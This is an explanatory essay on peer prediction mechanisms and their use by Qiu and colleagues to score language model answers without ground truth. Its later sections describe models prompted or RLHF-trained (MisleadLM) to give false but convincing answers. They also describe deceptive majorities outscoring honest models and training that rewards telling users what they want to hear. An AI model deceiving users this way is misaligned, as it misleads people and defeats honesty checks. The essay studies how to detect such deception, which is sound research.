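These methods all compare reports, but their first proofs used separate pieces of algebra. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) gives one principle behind them. When everyone is honest, each method, after at most a small adjustment, rewards participants with some measure of the mutual information between their reports. Any dishonest strategy amounts to processing what a participant knows before reporting it, which can reduce the mutual information but not increase it.

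Correlated agreement measures how far the frequencies of pairs of reports depart from what independent reports would produce. Independent readers would produce each of the four possible pairs, such as "valid" and "flawed", 25% of the time. Ann and Ben produce each matching pair 34% of the time and each mismatched pair 16% of the time. The four differences of 0.09 add up to 0.36, and half of that is the 0.18 they earn.

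Kong and Schoenebeck prove that under the logarithmic rule, learning something improves a forecaster's score, on average, by the mutual information between what they learn and what they are forecasting. Mutual information is the standard measure of how much information two variables share.

The principle also led to new rules. If Ann and Ben judge a very large number of similar proofs, a designer can count the pairs of reports and pay each reader the mutual information between their reports directly. In the limit of infinitely many questions, no strategy earns more than honesty, whatever the other participants do, which is a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium. But a dishonest strategy can earn just as much. If Ann alone reversed all her reports, the counts would show 68% disagreement instead of 68% agreement, and her payment would be the same.

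### Source, target and expert

Schoenebeck and Yu wanted the guarantees of Prelec's method with only three participants and one question. Their example is three friends who watch a political debate and judge who won, each by different standards. The participants share a common prior, which the designer doesn't need to know. One participant, the source, gives an answer. Another, the target, also gives an answer. The third, the expert, forecasts the target's answer before hearing the source's and again afterwards. The source earns the improvement in the forecast. If s is the source's report and t is the target's, the payment is

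log₂ P(t | s) − log₂ P(t)

where P(t) is the probability that the expert first gave to the target's report and P(t | s) is the probability after hearing the source. The expert earns a proper score for the forecasts. Someone who only ever served as the target would have no reason to be honest, so participants can take turns in the roles. Schoenebeck and Yu also designed a version that pays the target for the improvement.

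Let Ann be the source and Ben the target, with valid and flawed proofs equally common. The expert first gives a 50% chance to each of Ben's possible reports. After Ann says "flawed", the expert raises the chance that Ben will say "flawed" to 68%. If he does, Ann earns log₂(0.68/0.50) ≈ 0.444. If he doesn't, she earns log₂(0.32/0.50) ≈ −0.644. When both readers are honest, her average is

0.68 × 0.444 − 0.32 × 0.644 ≈ 0.096

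Rewards are in bits, where one bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin. Ann earns less than a tenth of a bit because knowing one of two judgements that are each 80% reliable gives little information about the other. If she alone reports the opposite of what she thinks, while the expert assumes she is honest, she matches Ben only 32% of the time and earns about −0.30 bits on average. If she alone calls every proof valid, she matches him half the time and earns about −0.10 bits on average.

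### Why honesty is an equilibrium and no equilibrium pays more

Suppose that Ben reports honestly and that the expert forecasts honestly, assuming both readers are honest. Ann has reached judgement s and is considering report r. She believes that Ben will report t with probability P(t | s), because she shares the expert's prior. After hearing r, the expert will forecast P(t | r). The first forecast is the same whatever she reports, so it makes no difference to her choice. What she gains by reporting s instead of r is, on average,

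Σₜ P(t | s) log₂ [ P(t | s) / P(t | r) ]

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her belief and the forecast that her report would produce. It is never negative, because the natural logarithm of any positive number x is at most x − 1. Setting x = P(t | r) / P(t | s) shows that the sum, in natural logarithms, is at least

Σₜ P(t | s) [ 1 − P(t | r) / P(t | s) ] = Σₜ P(t | s) − Σₜ P(t | r) = 1 − 1 = 0

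Changing the base of the logarithm only rescales the sum. Ann therefore can't gain by misreporting, and she strictly loses if the two reports would lead to different forecasts. In the example, the divergence is 0.36 × log₂(0.68/0.32) ≈ 0.39, which is the gap between the 0.096 she earns by being honest and the −0.30 she earns by lying. The same argument applies to Ben when he is the source. The expert also does best by forecasting honestly, because the logarithmic rule is proper, so honesty is an equilibrium.

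Other equilibria may exist, but none pays the readers more. In any equilibrium, the expert maximises the forecasting score by allowing for the strategies that Ann and Ben use, so Ann's average payment is the mutual information between her report and Ben's. Suppose she turns her judgement s into her report r by some rule, such as reversing it, adding random errors or ignoring it. Since r depends only on s, it adds nothing once s is known, so an expert who heard s would forecast P(t | s). That expert's average advantage in score over one who hears only r is the average divergence of P(t | s) from P(t | r), which is never negative. Ann's rule therefore cannot increase her payment.

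Mutual information is symmetric, so Ben's processing cannot increase it either. In any equilibrium, replacing Ann's report with her honest judgement, and then Ben's with his, never lowers the mutual information. When both are honest it is 0.096 bits, so no equilibrium gives a higher reward than that. Schoenebeck and Yu need the logarithmic rule for this second result, but any strictly proper scoring rule would make honesty an equilibrium.

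The limit applies to the readers' payments. An expert who received raw logarithmic scores would prefer everyone to give the same answer every time, because it could then forecast perfectly and score 0, while its forecasts after an honest report average −0.90. It therefore matters that the expert cannot influence the strategies of the people it forecasts.

### Flipped and uninformative equilibria

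The second proof shows that no equilibrium pays more than honesty, but other equilibria may pay the same. The table gives Ann's average payment in the example under different rules and strategies.

| Strategies | Payment for agreement | Correlated agreement | Logarithmic payment, expert assumes honesty | Logarithmic payment, expert knows the strategies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both honest | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
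| Ann alone flips her reports | 0.32 | −0.18 | −0.30 | 0.096 |
| Ann alone always says "valid" | 0.50 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Both flip their reports | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Both always say "valid" | 1.00 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |

If both readers call every valid-looking proof flawed and every flawed-looking proof valid, they still agree 68% of the time. The expert doesn't have to adapt here, because the two answers remain equally common. When 90% of proofs are valid, the expert would first have to learn that "flawed" had become the usual answer. The flipped equilibrium would then again give the same reward as the honest one.

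Kong and Schoenebeck prove that a designer who lacks the prior cannot guarantee that honesty pays more than flipping every report. Suppose 90% of proofs are valid in one course and 90% are flawed in another. Honest reports in the first course look exactly like flipped reports in the second, and vice versa. A payment that depends only on reports must therefore pay the same for honesty in one course as for flipping in the other. If honesty paid more than flipping in the first course, flipping would pay more than honesty in the second, so no rule can make honesty pay more in both.

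Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, point out that knowing which answer should be more common may be enough to tell honest reports from flipped ones. If 90% of proofs are valid and most readers report "flawed", they must be flipping. If both answers are equally common, this doesn't help, and the designer would need some other link to the truth. Kong and Schoenebeck consider flipping an unnatural and risky strategy that takes as much effort as honesty, so they regard the remaining guarantee as strong. This is a fair argument about people who would have to arrange the flip among themselves.

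Uninformative equilibria are harder to dismiss because they take less effort. If Ben calls every proof valid, an expert who knows this forecasts his report with certainty, and nothing Ann says can improve the forecast. She earns nothing by reading the proof, so she may as well call everything valid too. Gao and colleagues note that every peer prediction method has such equilibria, since participants can earn rewards only for coordinating with each other. Feng and colleagues show that correlated agreement, with two participants, two possible answers and positively correlated judgements, has only three types of equilibrium: honest, flipped and uninformative. Their result assumes that each participant keeps to one strategy across all questions. (Whether participants who learn from their payments would reach the honest equilibrium is a separate question.)

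The rules that pay mutual information at least make the uninformative equilibria unattractive, because those equilibria pay 0. But not reading can still be sensible when reading takes effort. If reading a proof costs Ann 0.03, reading it and answering honestly leaves her with 0.066 when Ben does the same, and with a loss of 0.03 when he doesn't read. The designer can multiply all the payments to cover a higher cost of reading, but this can't make it worthwhile to be the only reader, whose payment stays at 0.

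### Irrelevant features that everyone can see

The theorem that no equilibrium gives a higher reward than honesty assumes that readers know nothing about the proof they are judging except the judgement they formed by reading it. Gao and colleagues object that people can usually see much more. Different students grading the same essay can all tell at a glance how long it is, how it is formatted and whether it is full of grammatical errors. A restaurant reviewer can judge the decor without eating anything.

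Suppose half of all proofs run to more than a page, and length has nothing to do with validity. Ann and Ben both call the long proofs flawed and the short ones valid. An expert who hasn't seen the proof can predict Ben's report with only 50% confidence, but Ann's report raises that to 100%. Ann therefore earns log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, about ten times the reward for honest reports, and neither of them has to read the proof. The arrangement is also stable, because if Ann went back to honest reports, an expert who had become certain of Ben's report after seeing hers would be wrong half the time, and the logarithmic rule puts no limit on how much Ann could lose.

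This doesn't contradict the proof. Ann and Ben share 1.096 bits of information about each proof they judge, counting both the judgement and the length. Reporting only their honest judgements leaves out the 1 bit that comes from the length. Correlated agreement has the same problem on a smaller scale, since reporting by length earns 0.50 and honest reporting earns 0.18.

Gao and colleagues prove that if a rule calculates payments from reports alone and the designer doesn't know how the participants' information is distributed, the rule cannot guarantee that honest reports of the intended information will always be the best-paid equilibrium. For every such rule, there are settings in which some other equilibrium pays everyone at least as much and someone more. The designer therefore cannot use payments alone to specify that she cares about validity and not length.

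A partial defence follows from Kong and Schoenebeck's account. If the expert can see the length before making the first forecast, and knows how the readers use it, that forecast already gives Ben's report 100%. Ann's report then adds nothing to the forecast and earns nothing, while two honest readers still earn 0.096. An expert who can see everything the participants can see with little effort therefore removes much of the temptation. The defence fails for any feature that the participants notice and the expert doesn't, and Gao and colleagues' proof means a designer cannot rule out such features by choosing a better formula.

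### Checking a few answers against the truth

Gao and colleagues' remedy is to check some of the reports. In a large class, teaching assistants can grade a few of the assignments, and a student earns a reward for matching the assistant's grade on those and a fixed amount on all the others. Since no student knows in advance which assignments will be checked, honesty can be the best strategy on every assignment, whatever the other students do. Gao and colleagues, who include two designers of a system of this kind, report that it worked well over three years of a large class.

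Gao and colleagues prove that, for every applicable peer prediction method they knew of, using it on the unchecked assignments requires more checks than paying a fixed amount for them, even though peer prediction extracts some information from those assignments. The example shows why. Suppose a check reveals the truth and pays 1 for a correct report, and that reading a proof costs 0.03. Ann expects 0.80 from a check if she reads the proof and 0.50 if she goes by its length. With a fixed payment for unchecked proofs, reading is worthwhile if 0.30q > 0.03, where q is the share of proofs checked. The designer therefore has to check a little more than 10% of them.

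Now suppose that unchecked proofs pay by correlated agreement. On those, going by length earns both readers 0.32 more than honesty does. For honesty to be the better-paid arrangement, the checks have to make up for that as well:

0.30q > 0.32(1 − q) + 0.03

The designer then has to check more than 56% of the proofs. Reducing the payment for agreement lowers this share towards 10%, but never below it. In this setting, any payment for agreement increases the incentive to answer dishonestly, which the checks have to offset.

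De Alfaro and colleagues proposed a different combination, in which the students form a tree. Trusted graders check the students at the top, and each lower layer earns rewards by peer prediction. If the top layer has enough reason to be honest, so does the layer below, and so on down the tree, so honesty is the only equilibrium. This works only if each student knows which layer they are in.

Any check needs some questions whose answers a trusted person can find. Kamble and colleagues point out that this is impractical when answers are subjective or when the truth is hard to obtain for many questions. The person answering must also be unable to tell which questions will be checked. If Ann could tell which proofs the assistants were able to grade, she could read those carefully and judge the others by length. Gao and colleagues' result is therefore a strong reason to prefer spot checks wherever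 they are possible. On questions that nobody can check, peer prediction may be the only one of the two methods available, but it still has the problem of irrelevant features.

### What the common prior buys

The proof that honesty is an equilibrium relied on the expert's forecast being equal to Ann's belief after she reports honestly. The common prior guarantees this. Without a common prior, an honest report may produce a forecast that Ann considers worse than the one a lie would produce.

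Suppose Ann believes that half of all proofs are flawed, while the expert believes that 10% are. Ann judges a proof valid and expects Ben to call it flawed with probability 32%. The expert's initial forecast of that probability is 26%. If Ann honestly reports "valid", the forecast falls to 22%, which is 10 points from her own figure. If she reports "flawed", it rises to 38%, which is only 6 points away. She expects to lose about 0.03 by being honest and to roughly break even by lying. Ann and the expert both reason correctly and want accurate forecasts, and they disagree only about how common flawed proofs are.

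The method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser requires the designer to share the prior too. They suggested estimating it from past ratings, but Witkowski and Parkes find this circular, because past ratings are a good guide to the prior only if people rated honestly without any special payment, and in that case there was no problem to solve. Methods that use many questions can replace the prior with counts of actual reports, but they have to assume that the questions are alike.

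Witkowski and Parkes avoid the assumption by asking each participant to forecast another participant's judgement twice, once before seeing the item and once after. If Ann's forecast that Ben will say "flawed" rises from 50% to 68%, she must have found a flaw. The same is true of someone with a different prior whose forecast rises from 26% to 38%. Scoring both forecasts with a proper scoring rule makes it best to report them honestly, and participants don't need to share a prior. The method works only for questions with two possible answers, and only if the designer can ask for the first forecast before the participant sees the item. For language models, Qiu and colleagues instead rely on large, varied pools of participants and experts to average out differences between priors.

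## Scoring language models by mutual prediction

Ann had only two possible reports, so the expert needed probabilities for "valid" and "flawed". A language model answers in paragraphs, and nobody could list every paragraph it might write. But a second language model can assign a probability to any text, so it can take the expert's place. Qiu and colleagues use a second model in this way to apply Schoenebeck and Yu's rule to language models. Their procedure scores each model's answer to each question, and a developer can use the scores to compare models or build training pairs.

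### How the score works

Several models, called participants, answer the same question independently. For every pair of participants, a program treats one as the source and the other as the target, and gives the expert a prompt about two students, Alice (the source) and Bob (the target). The prompt contains three earlier questions with both students' answers, then the new question with only Alice's answer, and the expert fills in Bob's.

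The expert doesn't actually write an answer. The program puts Bob's real answer in the blank and records the probability that the expert gives to each token in turn. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole answer. The program then repeats the calculation with a prompt that leaves out Alice and everything she wrote. The source's score for this pair is

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

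The score is positive if reading the source's answer made the target's answer easier to predict. A source's final score is its average over all targets and experts.

Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with a question about when the best evidence rule, a legal rule about documentary evidence, does not apply. Participants called Ruth and Grace gave sensible answers, while Eve invented an exception for trained mind-reading specialists. The expert gave one of the other answers a log-probability of −309.0 without Eve's answer and −325.4 with it, so Eve's score for that pair was −16.4. Only the difference matters, because any particular paragraph is extremely improbable. Over all targets, Ruth scored 34.9, Grace 33.8 and Eve −16.7.

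These totals include a score for how well each answer predicts itself. The basic version of the algorithm includes these self-pairs, but the proofs omit them. Omitting them seems wiser, because an expert can predict any answer by copying it, and copying raises the score most for long or odd answers to which the expert would otherwise have assigned a low probability.

The score covers the full text of an answer, and Qiu and colleagues note that the reasoning dominates the score because it makes up most of the tokens. A source can therefore earn points by helping the expert predict phrasing or layout. This is the problem of irrelevant features again, and the same partial defence applies. Both prompts show the expert how Bob usually writes, so the forecast made without Alice already reflects his general habits. The defence doesn't cover quirks that two models share on a particular question,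 such as an opening sentence that both learned from the same web page.

Scoring by mutual prediction takes more compute than asking an LLM judge. Qiu and colleagues report that scoring answers to about 37,000 questions takes 20 to 80 GPU hours with two participants of 8 billion parameters and an expert of 7 billion. An LLM judge of the same size needs 10 to 30 GPU hours to grade one such participant. The compute needed for mutual prediction also rises steeply with the number of participants, because the number of ordered pairs grows from 2 with two participants to 240 with sixteen.

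### A guarantee for participants with different priors

Schoenebeck and Yu's guarantee assumes a common prior, which language models trained on different data are unlikely to have. Qiu and colleagues first extend the guarantee to any number of participants and experts under a common prior. They state that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward for every agent, but they prove this only for the participants. The claim is false for the experts, who receive raw logarithmic scores.

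Their second theorem drops the assumption of a common prior and treats the priors of all participants and experts as independent draws from one population. A single expert with an unusual prior can make lying more rewarding than honesty, as when Ann's expert believed that only 10% of proofs were flawed. With many experts, the unusual priors tend to cancel out. This version averages the experts' probabilities before taking the logarithm. If two experts assign an answer probabilities of 20% and 80%, the program uses ln 0.5 = −0.69, whereas averaging the two logarithms would give −0.92.

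Under the theorem, if the pool is large enough, honesty is very likely to be an approximate equilibrium, in which no participant expects to gain more than a small amount ε by deviating alone. The required size depends on ε, the accepted risk δ that the guarantee fails, the number of possible answers and two constants. I₀ limits how much one participant's answer can change the log-probability of another's, and L₀ limits how far two members of the population can differ on the log-probability of an answer. If both constants are 1, each limit is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

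With these constants, the stated bound requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts when there are four possible answers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. That makes about 3.4 billion combinations of source, target and expert for every question. The experiments used between two and sixteen participants, usually with a single expert. An ε of 0.1 isn't an especially strict tolerance either, since it is larger than Ann's whole reward for honest reports, which was 0.096 bits, or 0.067 in natural logarithms.

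The real requirement is probably higher still, because the theorem and its proof disagree. In the theorem, the required numbers grow with 1/ε, but in the proof they grow with 1/ε². The proof's condition on the number of experts is

(16 L₀ / ε²) log( L₀ / ε² + 1/δ )

which comes to about 7,700 with the same values. The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of a sample is likely to stray from the true average. Halving the error under this inequality takes four times the sample, so the proof's power of ε is the more plausible one.

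Free text makes the requirement vastly larger. In Qiu and colleagues' example, the possible answers are all strings of up to 1,024 characters, of which there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰. The constants also grow. I₀ limits the size of the score for a pair, so Eve's −16.4 would need an I₀ of at least 16.4 instead of 1. The experiments also depart from the assumption of independent draws, because many of them use copies of one model as participants and a much smaller model as the expert. The theorem is a reason to expect large, varied pools to help, but its guarantee doesn't cover the experiments.

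### Detecting deceptive answers

The score therefore has to be tested in practice. Qiu and colleagues assembled 37,079 questions in 85 domains from existing tests of mathematics, science, law, medicine, reading comprehension and other subjects. They reworded multiple-choice questions so that models had to write their own answers, and used the known answers only to check the results.

To test for deception, Qiu and colleagues used several copies of one model as participants. They told some copies to be informative and others to give false but extremely convincing answers, then removed any caveats or admissions of falsehood. The participant models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, all open models from 2024. The six experts ranged in size from SmolLM-135M, with 135 million parameters, to Qwen2.5-7B. For each combination of participant model and expert, they fitted a logistic regression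 that predicted from the score whether an answer was honest, and measured how far its probabilities were from the truth.

The expert's scores predicted honesty better when the expert was smaller relative to the participants. They still predicted it well when participants were more than 100 times the expert's size, and they improved as the pool grew from two participants to sixteen. LLM judges' grades predicted honesty less well as the size gap widened, and they did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size. With large participants, scores from the 135M expert predicted honesty better than grades from a 7B judge. Combining experts tended to work better than using the best single one, provided the smaller experts received more weight.

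Part of this advantage may be unrelated to incentives. The LLM judge scored each answer separately, using whole numbers from 1 to 10, while peer prediction used answers from at least two participants. Adding worked examples to the judge's prompt did not change the comparison much. A fairer comparison would give the judge all the participants' answers together.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the score only measures similarity to an honest majority. They ran honest and deceptive versions of three models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B), so half the pool was deceptive and the honest and deceptive groups each contained a mix of models. Smaller experts were again better at telling honest answers from deceptive ones.

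They then replaced the prompted deceivers with MisleadLM, the question-answering model that Wen and colleagues had trained with RLHF, used the original Llama 2 7B as the honest participant, and found the same trend. This test is more realistic because nobody told MisleadLM to lie, but the flaws that Chandna and colleagues found in that model's training affect this test too. MisleadLM may also differ from Llama 2 in style, so its lower scores may not be due to deception alone.

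Another of their measurements shows no consistent advantage for small experts. It compares one honest copy of a model with one deceptive copy and counts how often the honest copy scores higher, which would be 50% of the time by chance. The table gives results for three of the six participant models and the average over all six.

| Expert | Qwen2.5-7B participants | Qwen2.5-1.5B participants | SmolLM-360M participants | Average over six participant models |
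| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM-360M | 78.5% | 65.5% | 54.1% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80.3% | 74.3% | 66.5% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.9% | 73.2% | 58.0% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.3% | 62.4% | 64.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1% | 80.6% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3% | 67.1% | 58.8% | 61.6% |

The best expert on average was one of the two largest, but something other than size evidently matters a great deal. With Qwen2.5-7B participants, the 3B expert did worse than chance, while the 1.5B and 7B experts from the same family did well.

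### Scores and correct answers

A model told to lie is easier to detect than one that is simply wrong, so Qiu and colleagues also measured how closely the score followed correctness when participants answered normally. The participants were three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the correlation between each method's score and correctness for experts or judges of different sizes.

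| Method | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Consistency-based method | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| LLM judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did best of the three methods with experts of up to 0.5B parameters. With a 7B expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones, while the 7B judge had the highest correlation in the table.

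Qiu and colleagues attribute the low values to a statistical artefact. A continuous score cannot correlate perfectly with a yes-or-no outcome, but the effect is usually modest. If the scores followed a bell curve and half the answers were correct, a score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would have a correlation of 0.80. The artefact therefore explains little of the gap between 0.19 and 1, and it can't make a positive correlation negative.

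The relationship looks stronger in averages over whole domains. With Llama 3.1 models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters as participants and Mistral-7B as the expert, the larger models generally scored higher. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.50 over all domains, but it ranged from 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

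These figures need some caution because the correlation for a single subject may depend on only a few points. Qiu and colleagues count 123 domains in science, technology, engineering and mathematics and 132 others, but the total of 255 is exactly three times the 85 domains in their data, so each point is probably one model's result in one domain. Still, the correlations of 0.66 for all the scientific and technical domains and 0.33 for the rest suggest a real difference.

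Qiu and colleagues suspect that participants' priors disagree less in scientific subjects. The pattern of mistakes may also matter. A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer and many wrong ones, so two models that agree are probably both right, but a general-knowledge question may have one wrong answer that is more popular than the truth. If this is the reason, the score works best in subjects where a developer can often check the answers anyway.

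### When half the pool deceives

Qiu and colleagues put one, two or three deceivers in a pool of four copies of Llama 3.1 8B. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a lone deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when there were two or three deceivers.

With SmolLM-360M as the expert, honest participants still scored higher when half the pool was deceptive. With three deceivers, the results were mixed. Qiu and colleagues also compared each participant's score with the score it would have received if it alone had switched from honesty to deception, or the reverse. By this measure, honesty scored higher on the whole with the small expert, whatever the number of deceivers.

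A participant's incentive depends on what it would gain or lose by changing its own answer. But a developer who builds DPO pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers is comparing different participants, so an honest answer can receive the lowest score even when it was that participant's best choice.

The deceivers in this experiment didn't coordinate, but their answers predicted one another because they were copies of one model with the same instructions. Models with similar training could also share a tendency to mislead, so a pool of them could have a deceptive majority without any coordination. The theorems cover only a participant that deviates alone. In slides on their work, Qiu and colleagues suggest making the pool large and diverse, perhaps by hiring people to join it, but they describe this as a heuristic rather than a robust solution.

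### Why a weaker expert might do better

Qiu and colleagues explain the advantage of weak experts by comparing the expert to a juror, the target to a defendant and the source to an informant. A juror as capable as the defendant can work out most of the answer alone, so the informant's testimony makes little difference. A weaker juror has to rely on the informant, so honest testimony helps more and false testimony does more harm. This should widen the gap between the scores for honest and false testimony.

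We can test this reasoning on Ann and Ben's proofs. Suppose half the proofs are flawed, and the expert also reads each one and judges it before forecasting Ben's report. The table shows Ann's average payment, in bits, when the expert assumes she is honest.

| Accuracy of the expert's own judgement | Ann is honest | Ann alone flips her reports | Cost of lying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (no better than chance) | 0.096 | −0.30 | 0.39 |
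| 80% | 0.049 | −0.17 | 0.22 |
| 95% | 0.006 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The explanation is right that Ann loses less by lying when the expert knows more. But her loss can only shrink to zero, so with a knowledgeable expert, dishonest reports should score the same as honest ones, not higher. The explanation therefore can't account for the correlation of −0.16 with a 7B expert, or for the higher scores of deceivers once they made up half the pool.

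A small extension of the argument might account for both. Suppose a strong expert gives an honest target a 95% chance of stating the right answer, and an honest source raises this to 98%. If these forecasts are accurate, the source earns about 0.02 bits on average. Suppose also that a deceptive target chooses among three tempting falsehoods, to which the expert gives equal chances. A deceptive source reveals which falsehood such models are most likely to choose, and the expert raises that one to 60% and lowers the others to 20% each. This source earns about 0.21 bits. Neither source improves the expert's forecasts much for targets of the other kind, so deceptive sources earn more when half the pool is deceptive. The same could happen with honest mistakes, if a wrong answer shows which error other models are likely to make. A weak expert doesn't know the right answer beforehand, so an honest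 source improves its forecasts much more.

Another possible explanation is that a capable expert uses the three earlier questions in the prompt to detect that Alice's answers were false, and allows for this when it interprets her new one. Lying did not lower Ann's score once the expert knew that she flipped her reports. A small model may be unable to learn a source's habits from three examples, and would then keep penalising the lies. Researchers could test this by removing the examples, or replacing a deceiver's earlier answers with honest ones, and checking whether large experts then detect deception as well as small ones do.

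Until someone settles this, developers have no reliable rule for choosing an expert. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several on questions with known answers and keeping the best. In their own results, a 0.5B expert tracked correctness best, but a 7B expert was best on average at telling honest copies from deceptive ones, so the choice depends on which measure a developer uses. The chosen expert must also work well on questions without known answers.

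### A misconception that most models share

The hardest case for peer prediction is when most participants honestly believe the same falsehood. Qiu and colleagues give a good example in their slides, which ask how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4. The obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii, but this leaves out the extra rotation from travelling around the larger circle. The question appeared in the 1982 SAT, an American university entrance exam, and the person who set it got the answer wrong.

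Their slides use this to explain the intuition behind peer prediction. Someone who knows that the answer is 4 can predict that many others will say 3, but someone who believes it is 3 has no reason to expect anyone to say 4. Asking people to predict each other's answers would therefore reveal who knows more. Under the source–target–expert rule, however, the source only says "4", without predicting anyone else's answer, and the expert has to work out what this implies about the target.

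Suppose the expert thinks the question is equally likely to be straightforward or a trap. If it is straightforward, 3 is correct and 98% of models say 3. If it is a trap, 4 is correct but only 10% of models say 4. Before seeing the source's answer, the expert gives the target a 6% chance of saying 4. The question is in fact a trap. The table compares this expert with one that takes the source's answer at face value and mostly expects the target to agree.

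| | Expert that allows for traps | Expert that takes answers at face value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the target says 4, before the source's answer | 6% | 6% |
| The same chance after the source says 4 | 8.7% | 50% |
| The same chance after the source says 3 | 5.8% | 3% |
| Average score for saying 4 | 0.016 bits | −0.51 bits |
| Average score for saying 3 | −0.002 bits | −0.06 bits |

The expert that allows for traps gives the correct answer a higher score even though 90% of targets contradict it. As in Prelec's method, the correct answer benefits from being more common than expected (10% against 6%). The second expert gives the correct answer a much lower score because it keeps predicting that targets will say 4 when they don't. A DPO pair built from the second expert's scores would train a model towards the misconception. It would also penalize honesty, since a model that knew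 the answer was 4 would score higher by saying 3.

A small language model is probably closer to the expert that takes answers at face value. It reads Alice's full argument just before it predicts Bob's answer, and allowing for traps requires some understanding of how other models go wrong. This conflicts with the advice to choose a weak expert to detect deception, because an expert too weak to solve a question may also be too weak to recognise a common mistake.

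Stanford AI Lab says in a post on X that language models predict other models' outputs better than they predict the truth. If so, they may easily predict the errors they share, and their success at predicting one another is weak evidence that they are right.

If every other model is certain to answer 3 and the expert already predicts this, a model that has the correct answer gains nothing by giving it, just as Ann had nothing to gain when Ben called every proof valid. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that a participant has no incentive to report information that it believes no other participant has. Their remedy is again a large and diverse pool, in which no participant can be sure that it is the only one with the information. But if the models learned the misconception from the same training text, adding more models trained on that text wouldn't help.

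## From an honest equilibrium to a trained policy

A payment rule can make honesty the best strategy, but a language model in training adopts that strategy only if the optimisation algorithm moves its policy towards honesty, one update at a time. Qiu and colleagues connect the incentive to the trained policy in a single clause, writing that using the payments as a training signal "translates incentive compatibility into the local optimality of honest policies".

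### What local optimality covers

Let U(π, honest others) be the expected reward of one model with policy π when the expert and all the other participants are honest and stay as they are. Under the assumptions of the equilibrium proof, including the common prior,

U(π, honest others) ≤ U(honest policy, honest others) for every policy π

Local optimality usually rules out only gains from small changes. This claim is stronger because no change to one model's policy, however large, increases that model's expected reward if the other models stay fixed. But it is also weaker in one respect, since it doesn't cover even a small change to two policies at once. It also doesn't determine where training starts, which optimum training reaches if there are several, or what happens if the other models are learning too.

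The equilibrium proof takes each participant's private judgement as given and considers only strategies for reporting it, but training a policy changes the weights that produce both the judgement and the report. Suppose Ann always reports honestly and is scored by correlated agreement, which rewards her for matching Ben on the same proof and penalises her for matching him on a different one. She currently earns 0.18. If she learns to judge every proof correctly, she will agree with Ben 80% of the time and earn 0.30. If she learns to make exactly the mistakes he makes, she will always agree with him and earn 0.50. She reports honestly in both cases, so the equilibrium proof doesn't determine which she learns, and the reward favours copying his mistakes.

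### Where the gradient leads

Correlated agreement is simple enough to work out where training would go. Let half the proofs be flawed. Suppose Ann reports honestly on a share h of them, reports the opposite of her judgement on a share f, and gives a fixed answer without reading the rest. Let a = h − f. This is 1 if she is always honest, −1 if she always flips her reports, and 0 if her reports carry no information. Two honest readers earn 0.18 each, an honest reader and a flipper earn −0.18, and a fixed answer from either reader earns both of them 0. Averaged over these combinations, each reader's expected payment is

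0.18 × a_Ann × a_Ben

If Ben doesn't change, the slope of this payment with respect to Ann's a is 0.18 × a_Ben. Training follows the slope, so it makes Ann more honest if Ben is honest more often than he flips, and less honest if he flips more often. If both start with a above zero, training raises both values until Ann and Ben are fully honest, and if both start below zero, it lowers them to the flipped equilibrium. Ann's slope is zero when a_Ben is zero, and so small when a_Ben is near zero that she learns slowly.

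Ann and Ben may also start on opposite sides of zero. If they adjust at the same rate, the one who starts further from zero draws the other to that side. If Ann starts at 0.6 and Ben at −0.4, Ann falls to about 0.45 while Ben climbs to zero, and then both rise to full honesty. If they start at 0.5 and −0.5, both drift towards zero.

An ordinary chat model probably starts above zero on most subjects, because it gives its best guess more often than the opposite. But the calculation applies separately to any group of questions that the models can recognise. Suppose a pool of models answers honestly about arithmetic but usually tells users what they want to hear about their business plans. If that makes *a* negative for business plans, training on this payment would make the models more honest about arithmetic and less honest about business plans, even if their average honesty was high at the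 start.

### Learners that follow past rewards

Real learners receive noisy rewards and don't follow the exact slope. Feng and colleagues study two such learners under a version of correlated agreement in which both agents judge a new item each round. An agent gains 1 if its report matches its partner's report in that round, and loses 1 if it matches its partner's report from the round before. Each agent can report honestly, report the opposite, always give one answer, or always give the other.

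Economists often assume that learners have no regret. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by sticking to the best single option throughout, and a no-regret algorithm makes the average regret per round shrink to zero. This doesn't guarantee honesty, though it seems a reasonable test of competent learning. If Ben says "valid" in every round, a "valid" from Ann matches both his current report and his previous one, and a "flawed" matches neither, so she earns 0 either way. She can say "valid" in every round too without regret (apart from the first round, which has no earlier report to compare with).

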